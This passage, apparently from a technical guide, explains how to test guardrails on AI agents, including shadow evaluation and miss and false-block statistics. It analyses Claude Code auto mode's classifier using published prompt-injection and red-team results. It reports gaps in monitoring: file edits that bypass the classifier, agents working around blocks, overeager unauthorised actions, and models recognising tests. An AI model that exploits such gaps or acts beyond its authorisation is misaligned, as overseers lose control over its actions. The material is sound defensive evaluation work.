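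A preview is enough when the main risk is a bad decision. Staff can see from a preview that $48,213 is the wrong amount, but they can't tell whether the payment code works, because that code doesn't run. To test the code, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, in which the write path runs in full but changes only a safe target outside production. Shadow evaluation is different from shadow mode, which is the other name for observe mode.

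| Question about the refund agent | Is a preview enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does it choose the right amount? | Yes | The preview contains the amount |
| Does a retry after a timeout pay the customer twice? | No | The payment code has to recognise the duplicate |
| Can two agents refund the same order at once? | No | The result depends on timing |
| May the agent's account refund an old order? | No | The payment system checks permission when the request arrives |
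| Does a partial refund leave the right balance? | No | Staff have to inspect the order afterwards |

The sandbox must match the live system in everything the test checks. If it gives every account full permission, the fourth test will pass regardless of the agent's real permissions.

GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs, and to record who made any later correction. If a clerk pays $40 after the agent proposed $48,213, that is evidence that the proposal was wrong, but a change made by a nightly program that converts the amount into another currency is not.

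### What observe mode can still affect

If a classifier in observe mode takes one second to check each tool call and the agent makes twelve calls, waiting for the verdicts adds twelve seconds to the customer's session.

The verdicts also cost money. At one cent each, verdicts on 50,000 tool calls a day cost $500, even if the classifier blocks nothing. If the classifier and the agent share a limit on model calls, the classifier can use up that limit and make the agent's calls fail.

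Observe mode copies data about every customer it covers into a log, including customers whose refunds nobody would question. Redaction protects the log, but if another company runs the classifier, that company still receives whatever the classifier reads. Some controls also act on their verdicts, for example by opening a ticket for staff or emailing the customer when they hold a refund, and observe mode has to suppress those actions too.

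### How a rule that blocked nothing stopped Cloudflare

The firewall rule behind Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 ran in simulate mode, but its text pattern could match the same text in many different ways, and the software tried them one after another. Graham-Cumming illustrates this with a simpler pattern that matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps. With two x's after the equals sign it takes 33, with three 45, and with twenty 555. These counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of x's after the equals sign. Doubling the length of a long text therefore almost quadruples the number of steps, and at 1,000 x's the formula gives about a million.

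A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's protection against excessive processor use by such patterns, during a rewrite meant to make the firewall use less processor time. The new rule didn't make the test suite run longer, so timing the existing tests wouldn't have exposed the problem. The stored requests probably contained no text that triggered it.

Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a commentary on the outage, lists one condition that allowed it or made it worse as running simulated rules on the same machines as enforced rules. If the simulated rules had run on separate machines, the pattern could have exhausted only the processors set aside for testing.

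The rule went out at 13:42 UTC. Although it blocked nothing, it led engineers to shut down the entire firewall at 14:07. The plan for reversing a rule was too slow because it required two complete builds of the firewall. The login service was also down, so staff couldn't log in to the internal control panel and had to use a bypass they had rarely practised. Traffic recovered by 14:09, but the firewall stayed off until 14:52, leaving customers without its working rules for 45 minutes.

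### Limiting those effects

The shop's wrapper waits at most 200 milliseconds for the control's verdict. If the wrapper only stops waiting, the check may keep running in the background, and unfinished checks can pile up until they use all the processor capacity. The wrapper should run the control in a separate process and end that process when time runs out.

Even with a strict time limit, slow checks may overload the machine. Suppose a machine with four processors handles 30 tool calls a second. At 3 milliseconds each, the checks use 9% of one processor. If every check runs for the full 200 milliseconds, they need six processors (30 × 0.2), two more than the machine has. The program should stop running the control after several timeouts in a row and alert staff. Stopping the control is safe in observe mode, but in enforce mode the refund limit still has to fail closed.

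Running the control outside the main request path is safer. The program pays the refund without waiting for the control's verdict and sends a copy of the request, with the order's price at that moment, to a queue that other machines process. If the queue fills up, the program discards entries instead of slowing customers down. It should count the discarded entries, because the missing verdicts will mostly come from busy periods. This setup also doesn't show how much delay enforcement will add, so the team has to measure that separately before the control can block anything.

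Load tests should send the control more traffic than the shop's busiest hour produces, including very long and oddly formatted messages. Measuring processor time at one message length and again at double that length can reveal the kind of growth in processor time that caused Cloudflare's outage. Graham-Cumming reported that Cloudflare then set out to have its test suite measure the performance of every rule and to adopt pattern-matching software with guaranteed limits on running time.

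Observe mode also needs an off switch that stops one control and leaves the enforced controls running. Engineers should test this switch on every kind of rule, as they do with the other mode switches.

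## Measuring misses and false blocks

A control's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose staff at the shop check 1,000 proposed refunds and find that 20 were wrong and the other 980 were owed. The refund limit blocked 12 of the wrong refunds and 30 of the owed ones. It allowed the other 8 wrong refunds, so its miss rate is 8/20, or 40%. Its false-block rate is 30/980, or about 3%.

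A single accuracy score doesn't show how many errors were misses and how many were false blocks. The limit correctly allowed or blocked 962 of the 1,000 refunds (96.2%), but a useless control that allowed all of them would have scored 98%.

Claude Code's auto mode makes a good real example, because Anthropic has published both rates for it and outsiders have tested it too.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

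Most file reads and edits in the project folder skip the classifier, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic exempts the edits because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. All other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls that start a helper agent.

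Some users set much broader rules in Manual mode, such as one that allows any Python script to run. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026) answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the model receives the same input again with a different final instruction, telling it to reason carefully before deciding. Only this second decision can block the call. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so Anthropic uses it only on the calls that the first stage flags.

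Both stages have to block a call to stop it, so their error rates combine like this:

```
false-block rate = f1 × f2
miss rate        = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2
```

Here f1 is the share of harmless calls that the first stage flags, and f2 is the share of those flagged calls that the second stage blocks. For dangerous calls, m1 is the share that the first stage allows, and m2 is the share of flagged calls that the second stage allows. Because the second stage receives only flagged calls, adding it can lower the false-block rate but not the miss rate.

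### Anthropic's offline tests

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of stored actions. The first contains ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' work. The second contains the 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authorisation, which Anthropic calls "overeager" actions. The third contains generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, for example by putting a password in a web address. Anthropic gives only percentages, so the counts and intervals here are calculated from them.

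| Test set | Error | After stage one | Both stages | Errors after both stages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | about 40 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | about 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 57 | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught.

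In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as consent. The engineers tried rewording its instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

The classifier missed overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic leaks, and the two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An overeager deletion can look like ordinary work, while sending a password to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user asked for. Pooling the two sets would give 66 misses in 1,052 cases, or 6.3%, but that rate would depend mostly on how many synthetic leaks Anthropic chose to generate. The shop should likewise report separate miss rates for refunds of the wrong amount and refunds that nobody requested.

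The 6.6% in the table doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, which may be an average over several runs. If so, the 17% may be an average too, and nine misses is only the nearest whole number.

### How much 52 cases can establish

Another 52 overeager actions would probably have produced a different number of misses. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate that allows for this. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small counts:

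```
         p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
range =  ------------------------------------------
                        1 + z²/n
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the range is 9.4% to 29.7%. If the true miss rate were at either end of this range, nine misses would be just within the variation expected by chance. For example, a classifier with a true miss rate of 30% would miss between 9 and 22 of 52 cases about 95% of the time. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.

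A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 7% to 28% here. It fails when a test finds no misses, because the range is then 0% to 0%, however few cases were tested.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. If Anthropic had collected 208 overeager actions and the classifier had missed 36, the observed miss rate would be the same but the interval would be about 13% to 23%. With only ten dangerous fixtures and one miss, the shop's interval would be 2% to 40%.

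These intervals account for chance but not for bias in the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases leave out any dangerous action that both the employees and the later checks overlooked. If those actions are harder for a classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is above 17% and could lie outside the interval.

### When a test finds no misses

Suppose the shop's classifier blocks all of *n* different dangerous refunds. If the cases are independent, the probability of this result is again (1 − *m*)^*n*, where *m* is now the miss rate across all dangerous refunds. The upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

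| Dangerous cases, all blocked | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes 299 cases with no misses. If the classifier misses one, the team needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim.

As with repeated runs of one case, a good control can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes a 299-case test only 22% of the time. To pass about three times in four, it would need a true miss rate near 0.1%.

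Each case also has to be a different dangerous refund. Running the $48,213 refund 299 times would bound how often the classifier misses that refund, but not how often it misses others, such as a $90 refund for the $40 lamp. The fixed limit always gives the same result for a given refund, but its miss rate in use is still unknown because the shop doesn't know what share of wrong refunds are for $100 or less.

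### False blocks over a long session

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% per call adds up over a long session. If the classifier checks 200 harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. At its rate of 8.5%, the first stage alone would cause about 17 false blocks in the same session, close to the total of 20 at which Claude Code stops relying on the classifier.

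Only calls that reach the classifier count towards the 200. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 test calls included file reads and edits, which skip the classifier. If they did, the false-block rate per checked call would be above 0.4%.

False blocks are also unlikely to be independent. If a developer's task uses an internal server that the classifier doesn't recognise, the classifier may block one call after another. Anthropic's documentation gives missing context about a user's infrastructure as the usual cause of repeated blocks. At the same average rate, clustered false blocks affect fewer sessions, with more blocks in each. A team should therefore report the share of sessions with a false block as well as the share of calls falsely blocked.

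In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. A false-block rate of 0.4% per call would produce the same 10% with no correct blocks at all, if each session had 26 checked calls and the false blocks were independent. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked calls to find out which explanation is right.

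### Rare dangerous calls

The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how often dangerous calls occur. If, for example, 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous, a million calls contain 100 dangerous ones. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier blocks 83 of them. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless calls, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

If *d* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the general formula is:

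```
share of blocks that are correct = d(1 − m) / ( d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f )
```

| Dangerous calls | Correct blocks per million calls | False blocks per million calls | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The same classifier can therefore look precise on a test set where half the cases are dangerous, while nearly all its blocks in daily use are wrong. It can still be useful if most false blocks cause only one retry, since 4,000 retries may be acceptable for stopping 83 dangerous calls. But if each block sent a refund to a clerk for review, the clerk would read about 49 requests for each one that should be blocked, and would soon expect every request to be fine. With dangerous calls this rare, the false-block rate would have to fall to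 about 1 in 12,000 for half of all blocks to be correct.

Live traffic is also a poor place to measure misses because dangerous calls are so rare. It takes about 30,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a shop with 500 refunds a day would need two months to reach that number. Collecting 52 dangerous calls would take about 520,000 calls on average, and collecting 299 about 3 million. A quiet month in observe mode can therefore give a good estimate of the false-block rate but very little information about the miss rate, which has to be measured with fixtures.

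Staff also can't find misses by reading the blocked calls. In the example, the 17 missed calls are among the roughly 996,000 that the classifier allowed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 160,000 allowed calls chosen at random.

When the first stage is strict, staff will find misses sooner if they sample mostly from the calls that it flagged and the second stage released. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 10 of the 17 misses would be among these 81,000 calls, or about 1 in 7,800, compared with 1 in 59,000 for allowed calls in general. Staff still need to review some of the other allowed calls, because the first stage would not have flagged the remaining seven misses.

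### Repeated attempts at the same scenario

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents with indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads. An attempt succeeded if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data or making a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded.

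The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs produced the 720 attempts by running 72 scenarios ten times each. An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so repeat runs add less information than new scenarios would. If all ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would have only 72 independent results and the bound would be about 4%.

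A standard formula covers the cases in between. If each scenario has *k* runs, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

```
effective number of cases = all attempts / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )
```

| ρ | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

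Testers usually estimate ρ by checking whether successes concentrate in a few scenarios. They can't do this when there are no successes, so the cautious choice is to report both the 0.4% and the 4%. Jing and colleagues disclose the same problem in their test of 160 inputs from 40 scenarios, warning that the inputs are not independent scenarios.

Repeated runs can still reveal an attack that works only one time in ten, which a single run would usually miss. But a team that can run 720 attempts and wants a tight bound would do better to run 720 scenarios once each.

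The test was also a weak measure of auto mode because the same Claude models, with all permission checks off, had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%. If three models faced 720 attempts each, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto mode's zero success rate is therefore mostly evidence about the models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results measure the underlying model more than the complete set of safeguards.

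Trajectory Labs' results for a competing product show more clearly what a control adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in the company's Codex coding agent, succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. These percentages match 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts, so the attacks succeeded about 70% less often with review on. These results don't show that Codex's review is better than auto mode, because the two controls faced different numbers of dangerous calls. To compare them, a tester would have to give both the same calls.

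Willison welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation. He didn't see how auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download files with a tool that secretly steals data. Testing one new scenario like this would be more informative than running an old one ten more times.

### AmPermBench and ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far higher error rates in auto mode with a test called AmPermBench. They gave a Claude Code agent 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named an exact target, and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many targets they covered and whether those targets were on a low-risk or high-risk system.

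For each request, a fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorised, and similar targets belonging to other people were next to them. The agent worked in isolated containers with mock tools that logged every change, so it couldn't harm a real system. Across the sessions, it attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them unsafe.

| Actions | Unsafe | Missed | Safe | Falsely blocked |
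|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The last row explains part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. If the agent tried to cancel someone else's job with a shell command, the classifier could block it. But the test environment kept its list of jobs in a file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited the file instead, and Claude Code allowed the edit without asking the classifier. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

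```
overall miss rate = share that skips the control
                    + share that reaches it × the control's own miss rate
                  = 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70
                  = 0.81
```

The shop could have the same problem. If 20% of wrong payments go out as store credit, through a tool the refund limit doesn't cover, even a perfect limit will miss that 20%.

It is unclear how often file edits cause this much harm outside the test. On many real systems, a central server keeps the list of jobs, so editing a local copy would not cancel any jobs. The risk is greater where files in the project control live equipment or services, as when teams manage their servers through configuration files.

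Skipped edits account for only 11 points of the gap, since the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that had gone wrong during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, so it often can't determine who owns a job with a plausible name. Ji and colleagues state that their rates aren't directly comparable with the 17% and don't contradict it. Neither figure predicts the miss rate at a company whose users make some clear requests and some vague ones.

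The test also shows a trade-off between misses and false blocks. On low-risk systems, auto mode missed 88.1% of unsafe actions and blocked 9.2% of safe ones. On high-risk systems, it missed 74.7% and blocked 34.8%. It was stricter where mistakes would do more harm, but this also stopped many authorised actions. The agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which added to the count of false blocks.

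The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with permission checks off. With only one run per task, this small difference could easily be due to chance.

Because actions in the same session can resemble each other, Ji and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole requests with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the miss rate each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 73.8% to 87.4%. Treating all 142 unsafe actions as independent gives 73.7% to 86.6%, so clustering mattered little here.

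Some of the paper's smaller claims need care. Ji and colleagues report that the miss rate fell from 94.4% for requests with a single named target to 77.6% for the broadest ones. They say the two intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they print, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, do. The trend also mostly disappears within each type of task. For restarting services, they give a false-block rate of 29.5%, but they divided the 13 false blocks by all 44 actions, including 4 unsafe ones. Dividing by the 40 safe actions gives 32.5%.

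The labels are another source of error. A language model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements disagreed with six. Changing those six labels moves the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. If all 30 were harmless actions that had been counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76% (85 out of 112). Labelling mistakes are therefore fairly unlikely to overturn the main result, though it applies only to one agent, four invented types of task and the version of auto mode that Anthropic offered in April 2026.

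### Apollo's retest

During Apollo Research's two-week pilot, Anthropic strengthened its classifier against the attacks Apollo had shared, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and those Apollo had held back.

The 7% is probably too favourable an estimate for new attacks of the same kind, because it includes the attacks the engineers had studied. Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for the held-out attacks or the number of attacks in either set, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short note on the pilot, confirms that Anthropic acted on its recommendations but contains no error rates, so both percentages come only from Anthropic.

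Testing both versions on the same attacks was a good choice because it shows which verdicts changed. Suppose the old version missed 24 of 200 attacks (12%) and the new one missed 14 of 200 (7%). If each version had faced a separate set of attacks, a gap at least this large would appear by luck about 9% of the time between equally good classifiers. Now suppose both faced the same attacks, and the new version caught 13 that the old one had missed but missed 3 that the old one had caught. If the versions were equally good, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would then occur only about 2% of the time, so the paired test gives stronger evidence of improvement from the same miss rates.

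A paired test also identifies the three attacks that only the new version missed. Engineers can read those cases and decide whether the change introduced a fault that an improved average would hide.

The published retest results don't include a false-block rate. A classifier can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything, so the fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% shows better accuracy only if false blocks didn't rise. The extra context may well have helped the classifier tell dangerous actions from harmless ones more accurately. To check this, Anthropic would need to report the strengthened version's false-block rate on ordinary calls like the 10,000 it tested in March.

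Those March figures no longer apply to the current product, because Anthropic has changed the default classifier model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 and now also gives the classifier the user's project instructions. Whenever the shop changes its own classifier's model, instructions or context, it should rerun both its dangerous and its harmless fixtures and compare each new verdict with the old one.

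## What passing tests do not show

A passing lamp test shows that version 7 of the refund limit returns "block" for a $48,213 refund on order 48213, and that the program around it then makes no payment. For a fixed rule, this result carries over well to live use. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that checks customer-service agents' tool calls against written rules. Rerunning the control on the logged inputs for 7,720 of its decisions from live runs produced the same decision every time. For a classifier, a pass supports only an estimate of how often it gets that input right.

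Even so, a team can't conclude from these tests that the whole agent is safe once the control is on.

### What the agent does after a block

Suppose a recorded run has nine steps. In the first three, the agent reads the complaint, finds the order and asks for a photo of the lamp. In step 4 it proposes the $48,213 refund, and the shop pays. In steps 5 to 9 it reads the receipt, marks the order as refunded, emails a confirmation, closes the case and thanks the customer.

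If the limit now blocks step 4, steps 5 to 9 are no longer evidence of what the agent would do, because they all follow from a payment that didn't happen. The agent would receive a refusal instead, and might do any of these things next:

| The agent's next move | Result |
|---|---|
| Asks the customer how much she paid | A short delay |
| Stops and hands the case to a clerk | The customer waits, and the clerk does the work |
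| Looks up the order and proposes $40 | The correct refund |
| Proposes $100, the most the limit allows | The shop loses $60 |

The lamp test passes in all four cases. Observe mode doesn't help here either, because the program ignores the verdict and the agent never receives a refusal. Any later verdicts in that session are therefore based on a conversation that enforcement would have changed.

The best remedy is to let a live model continue in a sandbox after it receives the refusal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a coding agent and 682 tasks in which careless work causes harm, such as a leaked password. Its control, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and examines the effects. If Caper blocks the command, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

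| How the task ended | No control | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| With harm | 19.7% | 6.7% |
| Finished safely | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| The agent declined or asked the user first | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| None of these (the remainder) | about 14% | about 26% |

Harm fell by 13 percentage points, but the agent also finished fewer tasks, and the share of tasks that ended with neither harm nor a useful result nearly doubled. A test that counted only correct blocks would not have shown this loss of useful work.

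Blocks worked much better on another 102 tasks, in which a harmless-looking tool contained code that destroyed files. Safe completions rose from 17.6% without a control to 60.8% with Caper. In a similar case, a user asked for a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables. After the block, the agent read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script. Because results differ so much between the two sets of tasks, the shop can't rely on either figure and has to measure its own agent on its own refunds.

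Agents seldom give up when they meet an obstacle. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without tight restrictions on network access, files and privileges. Their employer, Accomplish AI, funded the study. The agents received ordinary error messages with no explanation. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the restrictions, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

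The study measured cost and success, so it doesn't show how many workarounds would have been dangerous in a real company. Building a tool from source is usually harmless, but a refund agent with the same persistence might issue store credit when the limit blocks a payment.

The customer-service results are less encouraging. In the study by Sankar and colleagues, some agents repeated the blocked call. When the refusal stated only that the call had not run, the agents later completed 34 of 620 blocked actions properly (5.5%), for example by first getting the customer's confirmation. When the refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). These rates understate the agents' performance because the policy forbids some of the blocked actions outright, so the agents should never complete them. Overall task success was 72.7% without the control, 68.9% with the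 bare refusal and 70.9% when the refusal included the rule and hint. All the agents used models from the Qwen family, and the customers were simulated.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small open models found no safe alternative after nearly 85% of blocks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of that study's main finding as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it. The figures in *The Verifier Tax* also suggest that the blocks weren't the main problem. The agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the control rejected something and no other error occurred, and 21.3% of those with no rejections or errors.

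After three rejections in one turn, the program in the same study accepted the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 episodes, but a fixture that checked only whether the first verdict was "block" would have passed in all 28.

A live continuation also shows how false blocks affect the rest of the task. Anthropic reports that a false block by auto mode usually leads to one retry, but false blocks by other controls can do more harm. *TACT-Bench* (2026) includes a control that holds some calls until the agent completes a checklist step, such as asking for confirmation. In 1,242 harmless conversations, it blocked 322 calls that the task authorised. The agents later got 175 of these calls through, but the other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 conversations that contained them failed. Some of those 100 would probably have failed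 without the control, since it raised the total number of failures by only 83.

A control can pass its test and still leave the agent no way forward. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into controls. One of its draft rules blocked a shop's tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two that look up a customer, by email or by name and postcode, and the agent needs one of these to authenticate anyone. The system's own checks found the problem before the rule took effect. A fixture that expected the verdict "block" for an unauthenticated customer would have passed, even though the rule would have stopped every conversation.

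The agent's next move depends on the refusal, so the test has to use the exact text that the live program sends. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that the wording of a refusal determines whether an agent stops. That result is for search tools, but combined with the effect of explanations in the LeanGuard study, it is enough reason not to test with a placeholder such as "BLOCKED".

For the lamp refund, the test could run like this:

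1. Stub the agent's model calls up to and including the $48,213 proposal, so that every run reaches the block.
2. Run the refund limit live and return its real refusal text.
3. Let the model and a simulated customer continue, with payments, store credit and emails all going to the sandbox.
4. Repeat this 50 times and sort the endings into the four kinds in the first table, with a fifth for runs that loop or time out.
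5. Do the same for the $150 chair, where the block is the mistake.

If none of the 50 lamp runs ends in a second wrong refund, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test also inserts a mistake from another run into the live model's conversation, and the model may respond differently to that than to its own mistake.

Staff should also read the agent's replies. A control on tool calls can stop an agent from paying $48,213, but not from promising the payment in writing. In the LeanGuard study, attacks whose harm was in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the control on and 41.0% without it.

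### Inputs that no fixture contains

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers, even though the software had passed its tests. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why. The software detects attacks by comparing activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out as data files. In February 2024, the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values to compare with them provided only 20. While the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, the program never tried to read the missing value, so the mismatch did no harm.

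All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did every pattern of this type that the company had sent to customers before July. Neither the tests nor the trouble-free use of those patterns showed whether the software could handle a specific criterion in that field. On 19 July, the company released a pattern that had one. A separate validation program approved the pattern because it, too, was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the software on customers' machines tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

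CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific criterion in every field, and it now releases new patterns in stages. It also fuzz-tested the new type of pattern, feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that break it. It then set out to extend this testing to the code that handles other patterns.

The shop's fixtures could have a similar gap. Suppose the refund tool accepts a currency, and every fixture is in dollars. The limit compares only the number with 100, so it would allow a £90 refund, which is worth more than $100, and every fixture would still pass. To find such gaps, the team can list the values that each field of the refund tool takes across all the fixtures. If a field always has the same value, the fixtures don't test it. The uncatchable mutants in the Chronicle experiment had a related cause. As Chawla and Koul point out, each recording exercises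 only one input.

A list of fields won't show actions that never reach the control, such as the file edits that bypassed auto mode in AmPermBench. The team therefore also needs a list of every tool that can move money. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring test coverage in similar terms, such as how many of an agent's patterns of tool use the tests include, because counting the lines of code that run shows little about an agent.

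For a fixed rule, a proof can cover every input. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the control's decisions match the rules for every possible history of events. The proof assumes that the control receives accurate data, and it can't show that the rules are the right ones. A language model helped draft the rules from a written policy and people corrected them, but the proofs wouldn't reveal a missing rule. Similarly, the shop could prove that its limit blocks every refund above $100 and still refund $90 for the $40 lamp.

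Recorded fixtures can't represent attackers who adapt to the control, so a team that expects such attackers should have skilled testers attack each new version of the control.

### Changes after the recording

A test result applies to the model, tools and customers the shop had at the time. When the model changes, the agent may respond to blocks differently. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both kept working at blocked tasks. Under the strictest restrictions, Grok's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 167%, while Claude's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by only 21%.

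Results also depend on the program that runs the model. With no restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own program for coding agents, and 34.5% in a competitor's. With three runs per task, small differences between agents could be chance, but this one is large. A team that replaces the model or the program around it should therefore repeat its live tests, even if every stored call still gets the right verdict.

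The effect of a stored call can also change while its text stays the same. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a project. A file in the project determines whether the command deletes only temporary files or the source code and its entire history. If a fixture stores only the command with the verdict "allow", it keeps passing after someone edits that file. A shop would have the same problem with a tool that refunds "the whole order", because the amount depends on what the order contains. The fixture has to store the facts that determine the effect, and the control has to read them.

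Customers change as well. In the earlier sample, the limit's false-block rate was about 3% because about 3% of owed refunds were above $100. If the shop starts selling furniture and 20% of owed refunds are above $100, the false-block rate becomes 20%, even though the control hasn't changed and every fixture still passes.

The remedy is to record the date and all versions beside each measured rate, and to compare recent traffic with the fixtures at regular intervals. For the shop, useful comparisons include the share of refunds above $100 and the share that each tool pays out. Re-recording fixtures keeps their format up to date, but the team also has to remeasure its error rates on the new traffic.

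### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, leading models classified transcripts as tests or real use well above chance. The evidence on whether this changes their behaviour is mixed. In one study, making models more or less aware of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. A third found that such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

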